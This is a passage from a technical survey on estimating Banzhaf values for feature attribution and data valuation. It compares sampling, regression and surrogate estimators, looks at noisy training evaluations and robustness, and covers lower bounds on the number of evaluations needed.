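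The proof uses leverage scores, which measure how much a single row can influence a fit. The recommended scheme samples rows in proportion to their leverage. Every row in this table has the same leverage, m/2^m, so choosing rows by tossing fair coins already follows that scheme. A known lower bound for regression problems of this kind implies that only the logarithmic factor could be improved.

The corresponding bounds for reuse and separate sampling depend on the largest value of v² instead of γΣβ_i². Since γΣβ_i² is at most four times that maximum and usually much smaller, the regression bound is normally tighter. However, it grows with 1/δ while the others grow with log(1/δ), so it requires many samples for very high confidence.

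γ depends on the level of v, which no Banzhaf value does. It is 1.5 in the four-player game, but would be 634 if every coalition were worth 10 more. Adding the complements cancels any constant in v, so a guarantee based on Liu and colleagues' median γ of about 100 is far too pessimistic.

Their tests show this. The table gives the relative squared error of Kernel Banzhaf on the tree-model games described earlier, again with 20 evaluations per player. The last column is the median error of separate sampling divided by that of Kernel Banzhaf. Because both errors fall as 1/T, this ratio is also roughly how many times as many evaluations separate sampling would need to match Kernel Banzhaf's error.

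| Data set | Features | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Separate sampling ÷ Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 | 29 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 19 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 | 0.0022 | 14 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 18 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | over 38 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 | 23 |
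| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 15 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.0022 | 13 |

The median of 0.0006 on Adult corresponds to an error of about 2.4% in the whole vector of values. Reuse with group means had errors at least 40 times larger on every data set. Kernel Banzhaf also ranked the top 20% of features most accurately, especially on the larger data sets, and had the lowest errors on small neural networks.

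These games favour regression, which should do well on nearly additive models. Liu and colleagues did not test data valuation, where redundancy can leave little for an additive function to explain.

### Adding the complement of each coalition

Regression alone guarantees a fourfold saving over separate sampling, but the table shows savings of 13-fold or more. Much of the additional saving probably comes from the complements.

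Li and colleagues worked out when this technique, called paired sampling, helps the plain reuse estimator, which has no centring or regression. Let S′ be the complement of S. Summed over all players, the variance for a given number of evaluations is

- (4mE[v²] − Σβ_i²) / T without pairs, and
- (4mE[v²] − 4mE[v(S)v(S′)] − 2Σβ_i²) / T with pairs.

Pairing therefore helps exactly when 4mE[v(S)v(S′)] + Σβ_i² is positive. This holds whenever E[v(S)v(S′)] is positive, as it is when v is always positive. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the Shapley value, pairing helped when v was positive and could hurt when v took both signs, which agrees with the theorem.

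For positive games, most of this gain comes from removing a constant. Subtracting the average worth removes the same constant without using half the evaluations on complements. After centring, pairing helps only under the covariance condition given earlier, 4mCov(v(S), v(S′)) + Σβ_i² > 0, which is harder to meet.

Regression changes the condition again. Pairing lowers the variance of a regression with an intercept when

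4Cov(v(S), v(S′)) + Σβ_i² > 0.

Without the factor m, the condition is much easier to meet. It compares interactions among an even number of players with those among an odd number. In the ±1/2 coding, a two-player interaction is a term proportional to a_{S,i} a_{S,j}. Switching to the complement S′ reverses both signs and leaves the product unchanged, so the term cancels when the fit compares S with S′. The same happens with four players, six and so on. With three players, the product changes sign, so the term does not cancel, and its variance doubles because the sample contains only T/2 independent coalitions.

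Pairing therefore suits games in which players interact mainly two at a time. The games built from tree models appear to be of this kind. On the Adult dataset, regression without pairs would have an error of at most about 0.003, judging from the error of separate sampling, while Kernel Banzhaf, which uses pairs, had an error of 0.0006.

Voting is the opposite case. In a majority vote with an odd number of voters, exactly one of S and S′ wins, so v(S′) = 1 − v(S) and the second evaluation adds no information. Li and colleagues' condition for the plain estimator still holds, because E[v(S)v(S′)] is 0 and Σβ_i² is positive. With 101 voters, however, pairing lowers the plain estimator's variance by only 0.3%, while centring halves it. For group means and for regression with an intercept, pairing exactly doubles the variance. The Electoral College is almost the same, because both sides lose only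 in a tie.

The four-player game is close to this type because only one complementary pair, {A, D} and {B, C}, has no winner. The table gives the total variance over the four players, multiplied by T.

| Estimator | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, plain | 6.31 | 5.63 |
| Reuse, group means | 3.25 | 5.63 |
| Regression without intercept | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Regression with intercept | 1.19 | 1.50 |

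A user who samples coalitions independently should always fit an intercept. With paired samples, the intercept makes no difference because the constant cancels. To find out whether pairing helps, the user can fit the model to a small pilot sample of pairs. Pairing helps if the residuals of the two coalitions in a pair, S and S′, tend to have the same sign.

Adding a regression column for every pair of players also removes the variance from two-player interactions, without doubling the remaining variance. The new columns are orthogonal to the old ones, so the weights of the single players remain the Banzhaf values. But 100 players have 4,950 pairs, and the regression needs more sampled coalitions than columns.

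### Centring without a regression

Adalina, the algorithm of Li and colleagues that subtracts the average worth, does no better than group means for the Banzhaf value in large samples, so regression can improve on it in almost any game. But Adalina's memory use is low and grows with m, while regression has to store a table of m² numbers, which would take up about 8 terabytes for a million training examples.

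Adalina also works for other values, such as the Shapley value. Li and colleagues tested it on twelve data sets with 32 to 3,072 features, mostly with 1,000 evaluations per player. Among methods with the same memory limit, Adalina did consistently well except on the Shapley value, where a version of Kernel SHAP could do much better. They did not test Kernel Banzhaf, although its table for 3,072 players takes only about 75 megabytes.

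Using paired samples directly in Adalina cancels its centring, because the centring constant drops out of every pair. Li and colleagues instead recommend running Adalina on the function (v(S) − v(S′))/2, with half as many sampled coalitions.

### Any surrogate plus a correction

An additive fit is one example of a surrogate, a simpler function f whose Banzhaf values can be computed exactly. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow any surrogate of this kind. Banzhaf values are linear in the game, so

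β_i(v) = β_i(f) + β_i(v − f).

The user computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by sample reuse, applied to the differences v(S) − f(S). The estimate is unbiased for every f chosen independently of the sample. With the plain form of reuse, its variance is

(4E[(v − f)²] − β_i(v − f)²) / T.

A good surrogate makes the differences small, and a perfect one makes the variance zero. A bad surrogate increases the variance but does not bias the estimate.

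The surrogate can be based on the rules of the game. In the Council of the European Union, a winning coalition needs a minimum share of both the member states and the population. The population condition alone defines a weighted voting game f, and special algorithms can compute its Banzhaf values exactly. Then v − f is −1 for coalitions that meet the population condition but not the member-state condition, and 0 for all others. If 3% of all coalitions met only the population condition, the variance of each estimate would be at most 0.12/T.

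The user usually has to learn f from sampled evaluations. If f is additive and the same sample is used for the fit and the correction, least squares makes the residuals orthogonal to each column of the design matrix. The correction then sums to exactly zero, and the method reduces to the regression estimator. Witter and colleagues prove the analogous result for the Shapley value, where the method reduces to the existing Leverage SHAP estimator.

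More flexible surrogates, such as ensembles of decision trees, fit their training coalitions closely, so the differences v − f are smaller on the training sample than elsewhere. A correction computed from that sample is therefore too small, which pulls the estimate towards β_i(f).

Cross-fitting removes this bias. The user splits the sample into ten parts, trains a surrogate on nine of them, and computes the correction on the tenth. The user repeats this for each part and averages the ten results. Each surrogate is independent of the coalitions used to correct it, so the average is unbiased, and every evaluation is still used for both training and correction.

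Witter and colleagues prove an error bound for cross-fitting. With F parts and independently drawn coalitions, F²m/(ηδ) evaluations keep the sum of squared errors below 4ηE[(v − f)²] with probability at least 1 − δ, where f is the worst of the F surrogates. The bound is very cautious because bounding each part separately introduces the factor F², which is 100 for ten parts.

### When tree models pay off

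Witter and colleagues tested additive surrogates and gradient-boosted trees on eight data sets with 12 to 101 features. The games were again feature attributions, where a feature outside the coalition takes its value from a baseline point. For the four games with fewer than 30 players, they explained neural networks and computed the exact values by enumeration. For the four larger games, they explained random forests and computed the exact values with a special algorithm for those models.

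The table gives the mean relative squared errors for the Banzhaf value with 40 evaluations per player.

| Estimator | Fewer than 30 players | 30 or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with correction | 0.00021 | 0.00006 |
| Additive surrogate with correction | 0.00070 | 0.00015 |
| OFA | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| ARM | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| WSL | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| GELS | 0.100 | 0.114 |

The last four rows are general-purpose estimators from earlier work, which are weak baselines for the Banzhaf value. ARM uses half of the sample for coalitions that contain a player and half for those that do not, so it amounts to group means with half the data. WSL samples marginal contributions with the Shapley value's probabilities and then reweights them. GELS estimates all the values up to a shared constant, then uses a dummy player to find the constant. The comparison omits Kernel Banzhaf and separate sampling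 with fair coins.

This matters for the paper's headline figure, an error 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator, averaged over twelve different values. For the Banzhaf value alone, the ratio is 235 for the small games and more than 800 for the large ones. But the additive surrogate starts from Kernel Banzhaf, and against that baseline the trees lower the error by a factor of only 3.3 in the small games and 2.4 in the large ones. The large games also favour trees because the models behind them are made of trees. The small games come from neural networks, which give trees no such advantage, so the factor of 3.3 is more convincing.

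For Shapley values at 40 evaluations per player, the trees had 3.4 times less error than Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method, and 11 times less than averaging over random orderings.

Witter and colleagues also tested how cross-fitting affects Banzhaf value estimates. For trees, using the whole sample for both tasks instead of cross-fitting raised the error from 0.00023 to 0.00031 in the small games and from 0.00007 to 0.00019 in the large ones. Cross-fitting took seven to eight times as long because it trains ten models. For additive surrogates, errors were slightly lower without cross-fitting in both groups of games.

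Trees' second advantage is that their error shrinks faster than 1/T in large samples. The variance of a regression falls only as 1/T because the error of the best additive fit is fixed. A tree model fits v more closely as the sample grows, so E[(v − f)²] also falls. In small samples the trees fit v poorly, and for the Shapley value they did worse than Kernel SHAP. They are worth trying when the players interact strongly and the budget is at least a few dozen evaluations per player. In data valuation, fitting ten tree models takes little time compared with the training runs.

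A surrogate cannot learn from coalitions missing from the sample. A decision tree could represent the cluster of eleven examples exactly, but only if the sample included an empty coalition, which comes up on average once in 2,048 draws.

### Proxies without a correction

Some methods skip the correction and report the surrogate's own values. Machine-learning papers often call such a surrogate a proxy. Witter and colleagues describe one such method, ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees to v, keeps only the most influential interaction terms, and computes the values from those. Its estimates are biased, and the bias may not disappear as the sample grows.

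Whether a correction is worthwhile depends on the budget. Let g = v − f be the difference that the surrogate leaves. Without a correction, the sum of the squared errors is Σβ_i(g)². A plain correction from T new evaluations has an expected sum of (4mE[g²] − Σβ_i(g)²)/T, which is smaller only if

T > 4mE[g²] / Σβ_i(g)² − 1.

Since Σβ_i(g)² is at most 4E[g²], the threshold is at least m − 1 in any game. If only 5% of E[g²] comes from the additive part of g, the threshold is about 20 evaluations per player. With a very small budget, it is better to use all the evaluations to fit the proxy.

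This agrees with the published comparisons, although they concern the Shapley value. ProxySPEX was more accurate than Kernel SHAP with up to five evaluations per player and less accurate with moderate or large budgets.

### One error formula for all of these estimators

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that these methods differ less than they seem to. For reuse, regression and surrogates with a correction, the error in player i's estimate has the same form when the sample is large:

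β̂_i − β_i ≈ the average over the sampled coalitions of { w_i(S) [v(S) − h(S)] + β_i(h) − β_i }.

Here w_i(S) is ±1/(2^(m−1) q(S)), with a plus sign if S contains i, and q(S) is the probability of sampling S. For fair coin tosses the weight is simply ±2. The function h is a surrogate, even for methods that never mention one:

- For plain reuse, h is zero.
- For group means, h has just two values, the average worth of the coalitions with i and the average worth of those without i.
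- For regression, h is the best fit over all coalitions.
- For a surrogate with a correction, h is the surrogate itself.

The mean squared error is then the variance of w_i(S)[v(S) − h(S)] divided by T. Substituting each h reproduces the variances derived above, such as those for player A: 1.359/T under plain reuse, 0.594/T under group means and 0.297/T under regression.

The approximation omits a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/T but may grow with the number of players, and the paper bounds this remainder. For several Shapley estimators, the formula is accurate once T exceeds m by a factor between log m and (log m)⁴. Every row in the Banzhaf regression has equal leverage, so the general bound gives a factor of log m if v is bounded and the additive fit leaves a fixed share of the variance unexplained.

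The formula also shows that a user can choose both the surrogate and the sampling probabilities. Most methods fix the probabilities in advance, but the paper's own method, EASE, chooses both in two stages. It first draws a pilot sample to search for the surrogate and probabilities that minimize the estimated error, alternately improving one while holding the other fixed. To keep the search manageable, it gives all coalitions of the same size the same probability. It then draws a new sample with those probabilities and computes a cross-fitted estimate, using a surrogate chosen to minimize the error under the same formula.

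For the Banzhaf value, the ideal probability of sampling a coalition S is proportional to the surrogate's absolute error, |v(S) − h(S)|. In the four-player game with the additive surrogate, these probabilities would lower the total variance by 21%, while choosing probabilities by coalition size alone, as EASE does, would lower it by about 5%. Fair coins are already close to the best size-based choice in this game, so most of the improvement has to come from the surrogate. The sampling probabilities matter more for the Shapley value, which gives very small and very large coalitions much more weight.

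In the paper's experiments, EASE estimated a range of values with lower error than existing estimators given the same number of evaluations. But like other adaptive schemes, it cannot direct draws towards rare swings that its pilot sample missed.

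## Coalition values that are themselves noisy

The variances so far assume that evaluating the same coalition twice gives the same number. This is true of voting games, but two training runs of a neural network on the same examples give different accuracies because the initial weights and the data order are random. Feature attribution has the same problem when the user fills in the missing features at random. In both cases, an estimate contains measurement error from the evaluations on top of the sampling error.

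In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia define v(S) as the expected accuracy over the randomness of training. Each evaluation then returns v(S) + e, where e is noise with mean zero, so the estimators remain unbiased but their variance grows.

### How noise adds to the variance

Suppose the noise is independent across evaluations and has variance σ². With separate sampling, each marginal contribution is the difference of two measurements, so its noise has variance 2σ². Each player gets T/(2m) draws, so the noise adds 2σ² / (T/(2m)) = 4mσ²/T to the variance of each player's estimate.

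With reuse, the estimate is the difference between two means, each over about T/2 measurements, so the noise adds 2σ²/T + 2σ²/T = 4σ²/T to its variance. In a large sample, regression gives each measurement a weight of ±2/T, which also adds 4σ²/T. The table shows both parts of the variance, multiplied by T.

| Method | Sampling | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sampling | 2m Var(X_i) | 4mσ² |
| Reuse, group means | 4Var(v) − β_i² | 4σ² |
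| Regression with intercept | 4Var(v) − Σβ_j² | 4σ² |

With 500 training examples, 10,000 training runs and a noise standard deviation of one percentage point of accuracy, noise alone gives each estimated Banzhaf value a standard error of 0.45 percentage points under separate sampling and 0.02 under reuse or regression. A single example among 500 rarely changes accuracy by as much as 0.45 points.

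Noise can therefore reverse the earlier finding that separate sampling is more accurate than reuse in nearly additive games. In an exactly additive game, separate sampling has no sampling error, while reuse has a sampling variance of (m − 1)Σβ_j²/T summed over all players. With noise included, the two methods have equal total variance when σ² = Σβ_j²/(4m), which is Var(v)/m. With 100 players, reuse is better once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds a tenth of that of v.

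Training the models for S and S ∪ {i} from the same random seed may reduce the noise in separate sampling. If the two models' errors have correlation ρ, the noise term falls to 4mσ²(1 − ρ)/T. But ρ has to reach 1 − 1/m for this to match the noise term of sample reuse, which is 0.998 for m = 500 examples.

Liu and colleagues added normally distributed noise to every evaluation of their eight tree-model games. Kernel Banzhaf, their regression on paired coalitions, had the lowest error when the noise was small. As the noise grew, its error became level with that of reuse and of regression without pairs. Separate sampling had the highest error at every noise level they tried. This pattern is expected from the table, since the three methods that use every measurement for every player have the same noise term, which eventually dominates, while the noise term of separate sampling is m times larger.

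They also ran what they call an adversarial version, with noise only on the coalitions that contain one chosen player. The results were similar, as expected. Half of the measurements are now free of noise, which halves the noise term of every method and leaves the comparison unchanged. Noise with mean zero is a weak adversarial test. An adversary who raised the worth of every coalition containing player i by 0.1 would raise i's Banzhaf value by exactly 0.1, and no estimator could detect it.

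A tree surrogate with a correction has the same noise term as the sample-reuse estimator, because the correction uses the measured coalition values. Once the surrogate's own error is smaller than the noise, the corrected estimator's error falls no faster than 1/T.

Confidence intervals need no adjustment for independent noise, because the sample variance of the measured marginal contributions already includes it. The sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality also still hold, since a measured accuracy lies between 0 and 1. *Data Banzhaf* has a more pessimistic theorem, in which measured worths with a root-mean-square error of σ add an error of 2σ that no number of samples removes. The theorem covers the worst possible noise, which raises the worth of every coalition with i by σ and lowers the worth of every coalition without i by σ, whereas independent noise averages out.

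### New coalitions or repeated measurements

A user with noisy measurements may be tempted to train several models on each coalition and average their accuracies. With a fixed budget this always increases the variance. Suppose the user measures each coalition R times and so covers only T/R coalitions. Averaging divides the noise variance of each coalition by R, but there are R times fewer coalitions, so the noise term is unchanged. The sampling term becomes R times larger. For reuse the variance is

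[R(4Var(v) − β_i²) + 4σ²] / T,

which is smallest at R = 1. The same argument works for separate sampling and regression.

For a fixed total number of measurements, the precision lost by measuring each coalition repeatedly depends on how noisy the measurements are. If σ² equals Var(v) and the Banzhaf values are small, measuring each coalition five times instead of once triples the variance of the estimate. If σ² is ten times Var(v), it raises the variance by only 36%, because noise causes most of the error either way.

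Wang and Jia repeated evaluations for a different reason, to control the amount of noise in an experiment. They drew 2,000 coalitions from 500 images, trained on each up to 50 times, and treated the ranking from 50 repeats as the true ranking. The Banzhaf ranking stayed closest to its 50-repeat ranking, by a margin that grew as the number of repeats fell. For finding the true ranking, training once on each of 100,000 different coalitions would have taken the same number of runs and given a fiftieth of the sampling variance, with the same noise variance.

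In their feature-attribution tests on neural networks, Liu and colleagues computed each v(S) as an average over 50 baseline points that supply the missing features. If model runs take most of the computing time, using one randomly chosen baseline point per coalition and sampling 50 times as many coalitions would give a more accurate estimate with the same number of model runs.

Repeats are still useful in a few cases. Measuring each of a few dozen coalitions twice lets you estimate σ² as half the average squared difference between the paired measurements. Repeats can also be worthwhile when setting up a coalition takes much more work than measuring it again. Once every coalition has been measured, only repeats can reduce the remaining error.

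### The safety margin

Noise also affects which value to choose. Wang and Jia compared the semivalues, which are weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, and leave-one-out are all semivalues. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the player's marginal contribution to the coalition of everyone else.

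Their criterion is whether noise can change the order of two players. They call players i and j τ-distinguishable if, for every coalition size, replacing j by i raises the average worth of coalitions of that size by at least τ. The safety margin of a semivalue is the smallest Euclidean norm of a perturbation to the 2^m worths that reverses or ties the order of some τ-distinguishable pair in some game.

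The order of i and j depends on a weighted sum of v(S with i) − v(S with j) over the coalitions S of the other players. The cheapest way to reverse it is to put the largest errors where the weights are largest. A semivalue is therefore hardest to upset when all these weights are equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this exact. The published margins are

- τ for leave-one-out,
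- τ(m − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(m−2, s)) for the Shapley value, with s from 0 to m − 2, and
- τ × 2^(m/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue.

All three should be smaller by a factor of √2, because the proof includes the perturbation of S with i but not that of S with j. For leave-one-out, lowering one worth by τ/2 and raising another by τ/2 is enough. This does not change the ranking of the semivalues.

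A larger game has more coalition worths to perturb, so the margin is easier to interpret as an average error per coalition. The table gives the smallest root-mean-square error that can reverse the ranking of a pair of players, after correcting the factor of √2.

| Value | 10 players | 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.35τ | 0.35τ |
| Shapley | 0.13τ | 0.009τ |
| Leave-one-out | 0.022τ | 0.0007τ |

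Some other semivalues share the largest margin with the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia note that weights alternating between odd and even coalition sizes can do equally well, but dismiss such weights as unnatural. Li and Yu use a stricter definition of "semivalue", which requires that values do not change when a null player joins the game. Under this definition, only the Banzhaf value has the largest margin when there are four or more players.

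The margin describes the worst possible noise, while training noise is random. Wang and Jia list this as a limitation. They reply that the distribution of training noise is hard to derive even for a regression with one coefficient, and that hardware faults or attacks may also disturb the measurements.

If every coalition's worth has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of misranking a pair of players depends on the margin between them divided by σ. With ten players, a margin of τ and σ = 5τ, ranking the pair by values computed from all 1,024 noisy worths gives the wrong order about 1% of the time for the Banzhaf value, 20% for the Shapley value and 44% for leave-one-out.

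The more serious limitation is that the margin assumes all 2^m measurements are available. It grows exponentially because the noise is averaged over exponentially many coalitions. With only T evaluations, the noise variance is at least 4σ²/T, whatever the margin.

### The CIFAR-10 test

The best-known evidence for the Banzhaf value's robustness comes from the image dataset CIFAR-10. Wang and Jia gave wrong labels to 10% of 2,000 images and trained a small neural network on sampled coalitions. They computed each value five times with different training seeds and compared the rankings of 20 images. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

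According to the appendix, the three values also had different estimators, each of which used 50,000 sampled coalitions. The Banzhaf estimator reused every coalition for every image, so its noise variance was 4σ²/50,000. The Shapley estimator used random orderings of the images, and 50,000 coalitions are enough for only 25 orderings of 2,000 images. Its noise variance was therefore 2σ²/25, a thousand times larger. Sampling coalitions separately for each image would have given the Banzhaf value twice the noise variance of the Shapley value. The gap between 0.856 and 0.038 reflects the estimators at least as much as the values. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators, and say that they chose the best one known for each value.

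The five runs also used the same coalitions and differed only in their training seed. Sampling error was therefore the same in every run and made the rankings agree, whether or not they were right. If all the images had the same true Banzhaf value, the reuse estimates from two runs would still have a correlation of Var(v)/(Var(v) + σ²), or about 0.86 when Var(v) is six times σ². A high correlation in this design shows that training noise is small compared with everything else in the estimate, including the sampling error.

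A separate test used the values to find wrong labels. In a set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10% wrong labels, 22% of the images in the tenth with the lowest Banzhaf values were mislabelled, compared with 15% for the Shapley value and an expected 10% for a tenth chosen at random. The Banzhaf value did best on six of 13 data sets.

In their cleanest comparison, Wang and Jia avoided estimators by computing exact values for ten synthetic data points. They added independent normal noise to every coalition's worth and compared the rankings before and after. The Banzhaf value was the most robust, as the margin predicts, but they tested only a ten-player game.

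### Noise that depends on coalition size

Independent noise of equal variance favours the Banzhaf value. *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) shows that other kinds of noise can favour a different value. In its model, a coalition's noise is a product of random factors, one per player. A player's factor has variance σ₁₁ if the player is outside the coalition and σ₂₂ if inside, and the two factors have covariance σ₁₂. If σ₁₁ exceeds σ₂₂, small coalitions are noisier than large ones.

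They measure robustness by the entropy of the estimated values, a measure of their uncertainty, under the worst noise with the given covariances. If σ₁₂ is below both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value whose players join with probability

w = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂).

For σ₁₁ = 1.5, σ₂₂ = 0.5 and σ₁₂ = 0, this gives w = 0.75, which favours larger, less noisy coalitions. The ordinary Banzhaf value is the best choice only when σ₁₁ = σ₂₂.

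Li and Yu could fit this model to real training noise only for games with ten examples, where they could measure every coalition. The fitted w was 0.526 on one data set and 0.534 on another, close to the 1/2 that gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. For larger games they tried 21 values of w on 20 data sets, mostly with 1,000 training examples and 400,000 evaluations per value, and compared the rankings from ten seeds. The best w was below 1/2 on 16 data sets, above it on three and equal to it on one. On a data set of gas-sensor readings, the rank correlation was 0.959 at w = 0.05 and 0.729 at w = 1/2.

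These gains are somewhat overstated, because Li and Yu picked the best w after seeing the results. The ordinary Banzhaf value was among the 21 candidates, so the best w could not do worse. It still beat the Shapley value on all 20 data sets, although the Shapley estimator was again noisier.

Biased coins also increase the effect of noise. When samples are reused, noise of constant variance σ² adds σ²/(w(1 − w)T) to the variance of the estimate. This term is smallest at w = 1/2 and more than five times larger at w = 0.05. A small w can therefore help only if small coalitions are less noisy or separate the examples better.

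A stable ranking is not necessarily useful. On the data set 2dplanes, w = 0.80 gave the most consistent ranking, but w = 0.05 was best at finding wrong labels. Li and Yu conclude that no single semivalue is best everywhere.

### Disagreement about what to measure

More evaluations reduce noise but don't determine which v to measure. Diehl and Wilson argue that this choice makes data valuation with semivalues arbitrary and open to manipulation. Mean squared error and its square root rank models identically but can give training examples different values. The same problem arises with the relative weight of false positives and false negatives, and with the treatment of coalitions too small to train on. Someone who favours certain contributors can compute the values under several defensible choices and report the set that benefits those contributors most.

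In tests on five data sets, the choice of how to treat small coalitions hardly affected the Banzhaf ranking, in which they have little weight. Under the other two choices, the Banzhaf ranking was about as unstable as the Shapley ranking. Between 2% and 5% of examples moved into or out of the lowest-ranked tenth, depending on the choice. Leave-one-out, the value most sensitive to noise, keeps the same ranking when the root mean squared error replaces the mean squared error, because its ranking compares models that each lack one example.

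Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, found a clearer advantage for the Banzhaf value. They ranked training examples by accuracy and by F1-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. On seven of eight data sets, the two Banzhaf rankings agreed better than the two Shapley rankings. On a credit data set, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the Banzhaf value and −0.47 for the Shapley value, so the two Shapley rankings tended to be opposite. The exception was a data set called Pol, where the correlation was 0.40 for the Banzhaf value and 0.67 for the Shapley value.

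Tamine and colleagues compare two common metrics over the whole ranking, whereas Diehl and Wilson record the largest shift in each example over a set of candidate metrics. A user can check a particular case without training more models by storing every trained model's predictions, computing the worths under each plausible metric, and estimating the values from the same coalitions.

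## How many evaluations any estimator must use

Reuse, regression and surrogates have each cut the number of evaluations, and a better method might cut it further. To find the limit, theorists use the query model, in which an algorithm can learn about a game only by choosing a coalition S and receiving v(S). The algorithm may use all the values received so far to choose the next coalition. It may know a general property of the game in advance, such as that every worth is 0 or 1, but nothing else.

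This model counts only evaluations, and the algorithm may compute as much as it likes between them. The resulting limits concern information, so, as Bachrach and colleagues point out, they would hold even if P = NP, meaning that many computing problems that seem hard were in fact easy.

Computing exact Banzhaf values requires all 2^m evaluations in this model. Changing one coalition's worth from 0 to 1 raises each member's Banzhaf value by 1/2^(m−1) and lowers every other player's by the same amount, so an algorithm that skips even one coalition cannot guarantee the exact value for any player. For approximate values, the proofs use two games that have different Banzhaf values but give the algorithm the same answers.

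### Algorithms that use no random numbers

A deterministic algorithm always chooses the same next coalition to evaluate when its earlier evaluations have returned the same values. Bachrach and colleagues prove that, for some constant c, every deterministic algorithm with accuracy better than c/√m needs on the order of 2^m/√m evaluations.

Their proof uses games in which player i can change the outcome only by joining a coalition of exactly half the other players. With 21 players, coalitions with fewer than ten of the 20 others always lose, and those with more than ten always win, with or without i. A group of exactly ten others loses without i. There are 184,756 such groups, and the games differ only in which of them win when i joins. In one game none do, so i's Banzhaf value is 0. In each of the other games exactly half do, so i's value is 92,378/2^20, or about 0.088.

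Suppose the coalition loses every time the algorithm tries i with a group of ten. After 92,378 such evaluations, the other half of the groups could still all be swings. The algorithm therefore cannot tell whether i's Banzhaf value is 0 or 0.088, and any estimate is wrong by at least 0.044 in one of the two games. Random sampling gets within 0.044 of the true value with 97.5% probability after 1,132 draws, which take at most 2,264 evaluations.

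In the paper, a larger coalition wins only if it contains a smaller winning one. Under that rule, player i is also critical in most of the larger coalitions, so the proof's count of swings is wrong. The theorem holds if the rule is changed so that larger coalitions always win.

Deterministic algorithms can need exponentially many evaluations even for a coarse estimate. Let the number of players m be even, and suppose every coalition the algorithm evaluates wins exactly when it contains more than half of the players other than i. Even if the game is known to be monotone, a win without i determines i's marginal contribution only for coalitions that contain the evaluated one, and a loss with i determines it only for coalitions inside the evaluated one. Each evaluation therefore determines i's marginal contribution for at most 2^(m/2−1) of the 2^(m−1) coalitions without i. After q evaluations,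 i's Banzhaf value could still be 0 or as high as 1 − q/2^(m/2). With 100 players, both 0 and 0.55 remain possible after 500 trillion evaluations.

Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski found the same contrast for averages of monotone functions of continuous variables (*The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*, 2010). The number of evaluations that deterministic methods need grows exponentially with the number of variables, while random sampling needs about 1/ε² for any number of variables.

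Breaking this barrier takes little randomness. With 50 other players and ε = δ = 0.025, plain sampling tosses 50 coins for each of 3,506 draws, or 175,300 tosses in all. In *A Sample of Samplers*, Goldreich describes a way to generate a sequence of pairwise independent coalitions from 100 tosses. Chebyshev's inequality requires only pairwise independence, so 16,000 of these draws give the same guarantee. By a lower bound in the same survey, any method that uses 16,000 draws needs at least about 40 tosses.

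### The limit for randomized algorithms

For randomized algorithms, Bachrach and colleagues prove a weaker limit. If q(m) grows faster than every polynomial in m, no randomized algorithm with a polynomial number of evaluations can reach accuracy 1/q(m) with a fixed confidence above one half.

The proof uses Yao's principle. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so it is enough to find a random mixture of games on which every deterministic algorithm does badly. Here a coin toss chooses between a game in which i never helps and a game in which i swings 2^(m−1)/q coalitions, chosen at random from those that contain exactly half of the other players. In the second game, i's value is 1/q. Each evaluation finds a swing with probability at most on the order of √m/q, and until the algorithm finds one, it can only guess which game it was given. It therefore needs on the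 order of q/√m evaluations. For an accuracy of 1/2^√m, that number grows exponentially in √m.

When they introduce these theorems, Bachrach and colleagues write that sampling reaches accuracy 1/p(m) with on the order of p(m) ln(1/δ) samples. Their formula, with ε = 1/p, gives p² ln(2/δ)/2. For an accuracy of 0.01 with δ = 0.025, that is about 21,900 samples, whereas using p instead of p² would give about 220. Their conclusion still holds because the square of a polynomial is a polynomial. But the error obscures the gap between the lower bound, which grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, and the sampling method, whose sample count grows in proportion to 1/ε².

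*Data Banzhaf* has the same gap. Wang and Jia compare a game in which a player never swings with one in which the player swings a randomly chosen fraction 2ε of coalitions. An algorithm with error below ε must distinguish the two games, and each evaluation finds a swing with probability at most about 2ε, so the algorithm needs at least (1 − 2δ)/(2ε) evaluations. They call their reuse estimator close to optimal, up to an extra factor of 1/ε. At ε = δ = 0.025 the lower bound is 19 evaluations, while the estimator's guarantee requires thousands.

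Refining that pair of games could not close the gap, because a single swing proves that the player has power. If the player swings 5% of coalitions, 72 random draws include at least one swing with 97.5% probability. Goldreich calls finding one the hitting problem and notes that a method for estimating averages is overkill for it. Estimation is hardest when the player's value is near 1/2, so a stronger lower bound has to come from such games.

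### Two coins that are hard to tell apart

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. In a game built from this coin, every coalition without player i loses, and each coalition with i wins if its own toss of the coin lands heads. Player i's Banzhaf value is then the share of heads among 2^(m−1) tosses, which is very close to the coin's probability of heads. An algorithm that estimates this value with an error below ε can therefore determine which of the two probabilities the coin has.

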